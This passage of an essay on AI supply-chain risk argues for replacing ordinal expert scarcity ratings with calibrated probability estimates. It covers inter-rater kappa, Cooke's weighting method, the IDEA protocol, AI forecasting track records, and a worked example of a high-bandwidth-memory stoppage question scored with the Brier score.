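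(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0.59 if both experts use all four ratings equally often, because they would then agree a quarter of the time by chance. It falls to 0.38 if both call nearly everything either "tight" or "binding", because chance agreement rises to about half. Experts in the second case have shown much less ability to tell the inputs apart.

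Even a high kappa shows only that experts agree with one another. Finding out whether they are right requires comparing their judgements with events, but a rating of "tight" doesn't predict any particular event. An expert who called memory "tight" in 2025 could defend the rating whether prices rose by 10% or tripled.

The annual State of AI Report shows that public commentary can do better. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, the report counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial successes. The rate alone is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster can raise it by predicting only what is nearly certain, but readers can at least see which predictions failed.

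### The case for judgement

The risk consultant Talbot (2023) says in *What's wrong with risk matrices?* that critics of risk matrices sometimes blame the tool for the way people use it. He thinks looking at a matrix in isolation is as bad as trusting a quantitative model without considering what went into it. The models of AI's inputs give his view some support.

Anyone familiar with chip factories knows that ASML's machines have no substitute. An expert who rates them a "single point" is therefore right, and Bhattathiripad and Veetil's trade simulation, which assumes a uniform recovery rate, is wrong about them. Officials similarly overruled the American mineral model on tellurium.

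Data on new inputs are also scarce. High-bandwidth memory became a major business only a few years ago, so there is no long record of how buyers responded to past shortages. The elasticities in the models come mostly from older and broader industries. Even market shares involve judgement, because someone has to define the market.

A model can also present guesses as if they were measurements. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has a model of winner-take-all competition that gives the feedback between AI developers' advantages a "loop gain" of 1.2 to 2.0. The gain is the factor by which a lead grows in each round of feedback. After five rounds, a gain of 1.2 multiplies a lead by 2.5 and a gain of 2.0 multiplies it by 32, so the range covers both a modest advantage and complete dominance. No one derived these figures by measuring how developers' leads had grown, so it would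 have been more honest to say only that leads will probably widen. The model assumes even this, because its whole range lies above 1. If the true gain were 0.9, a lead would shrink by about 40% over five rounds.

These are good reasons to consult experts, but they don't justify recording their opinions as ordinal scores. An expert who knows enough to call memory "tight" can also estimate how many more accelerators the industry could build with 10% more memory. If the data are poor, the estimate should have a wide range. Krisper therefore recommends replacing risk matrices with ranges and probabilities.

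### Testing the experts first

Researchers have developed methods for getting such estimates from experts and checking their quality. The best known comes from the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

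If an expert's ranges are right, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall between the low and high values. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as this one by chance. An expert who captures only 10 of the 20 answers scores almost zero. A second score is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could capture almost any answer by giving a very wide range. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and they ignore experts whose calibration score falls below a minimum.

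Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The weighted combination scored higher than a plain average of the experts in 32 of them, but that test used the same questions to set the weights and to score the results. In a harder test, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest. The weighted combination still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Its calibration was somewhat worse than the plain average's, so the gain came from narrower ranges.

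The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) relies more on discussion. Experts first research a question and answer it privately, giving a lowest and highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see one another's answers and discuss why they differ. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. The group doesn't have to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to agree with its most senior member.

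Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual estimates, and discussion improved both. Discussion helped partly by revealing that people had understood the questions differently, as they very likely would with a word like "tight".

Neither test involved AI's supply chain, though test questions about it would be easy to write because memory makers publish results every quarter and researchers regularly estimate TSMC's packaging capacity. But an expert who predicts next quarter's shipments well may be no better than others at predicting how Beijing or Seoul would act in a crisis.

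### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record, and their errors have mostly been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

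| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
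| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey, was wrong by almost three decades even though it combined the views of more than a thousand specialists. Asking more people helps when their errors are unrelated, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and forecasters did better in other evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% on FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on most other measures. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Experts seem reasonably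 good at forecasting familiar measures a year ahead, and much worse at predicting how soon AI will do something for the first time.

Supply may be easier to forecast, because a factory that will open in 2028 is already under construction. But a shortage also depends on demand. An expert who underestimated AI's revenue in 2025 probably underestimated orders for accelerators too, and so would have rated the coming memory shortage as milder than it was. Scarcity ratings may therefore share the bias that Todd found, and nobody can check this while experts give the ratings only in words.

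### A question with an answer

A useful question about an input names the supplier, the length of the stoppage, the loss to measure and the way to measure it. For memory, it could be:

> Suppose that an accident stops all of SK Hynix's deliveries of high-bandwidth memory from 1 March to 31 August 2027, and that other suppliers operate normally. By what percentage would this reduce the total computing power used in the ten largest AI training runs that begin between September and December 2027?

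Specifying an accident helps separate the effects of a halt in deliveries from the effects of whatever caused it. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the answer to "if X happens, will Y follow?" doesn't show whether X causes Y. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad whoever governs. If SK Hynix stopped deliveries, one likely cause would be a war in Korea, which would also disrupt Samsung's factories and world shipping. Without a stated cause, experts would be estimating the damage from the war.

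A rough calculation gives experts a starting point. If the world's AI computing power doubles every nine months, chips from the latest six months make up 37% of the total (1 − 2^(−6/9)). Suppose SK Hynix's memory goes into 40% of those chips. If that memory were lost and nobody could replace any of it, the total would be about 15% smaller. If stockpiles, shorter memory stacks and extra output elsewhere replaced half, it would be about 7% smaller. Developers might also protect their largest training runs by leaving fewer chips for ordinary users. Experts who disagree about the answer can then find out whether they disagree about stockpiles, substitutes or the developers' priorities.

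Each expert would spread 100% across the possible answers, and one might give these probabilities:

| Fall in training computing power | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 25% |
| 5% to 10% | 35% |
| 10% to 15% | 25% |
| More than 15% | 15% |

We can check them with the Brier score. For each range, we subtract 1 from the probability if the result fell in that range and leave it unchanged if it didn't. We then square these numbers and add them up. Lower scores are better, and someone who knew nothing and gave every range 25% would always score 0.75. If the actual fall were 7%, the expert would score 0.57. If it were 12%, the expert would score 0.77, slightly worse than someone who knew nothing.

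Even after a stoppage, nobody could observe how large the training runs would have been without it. To score the answers, the organisers would have to ask for a forecast of normal growth beforehand and use outside estimates of the runs' actual size, since many developers keep that secret. The stoppage is also unlikely to happen. If its chance is 1% a year, the organisers would wait a century on average to score one answer.

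They can get around the second difficulty by asking related questions that will have answers in any case.

| Question | When the answer is due | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What share of high-bandwidth memory sales will SK Hynix have in the second quarter of 2027? | September 2027 | A market researcher named in advance |
| How many weeks of sales will Nvidia's inventories cover at the end of April 2027? | June 2027 | Nvidia's quarterly report |
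| If a memory factory loses at least two weeks of output in 2027, how far will its customers' shipments fall? | March 2028 | Company results |
| Will any memory maker require a customer to change how it trains or tests AI models in 2027? | January 2028 | A contract, company filing or court record |

Smaller accidents can show how easily buyers replace an input. Akimitsu describes research finding that firms lost the most in natural disasters when their suppliers made inputs that were specific to them and hard to replace. Other economists traced the damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake through chains of suppliers and customers. Such records could improve both an expert's estimates and a model's elasticities.

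AI systems could answer many such questions cheaply. One could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, which no panel of people would have the patience to do. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now running experiments in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Until such tests show that AI forecasters can answer "if" questions well, a panel should score them on the same questions as its human members.

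Only the table's question about training or testing conditions directly concerns power over AI. A panel might see a 1% chance that SK Hynix would demand such conditions, while expecting a stoppage to cut training by 7%. SK Hynix could then do serious damage but would be very unlikely to use that ability to influence how anyone develops AI. Its score would still be 12 if the demand were almost certain.
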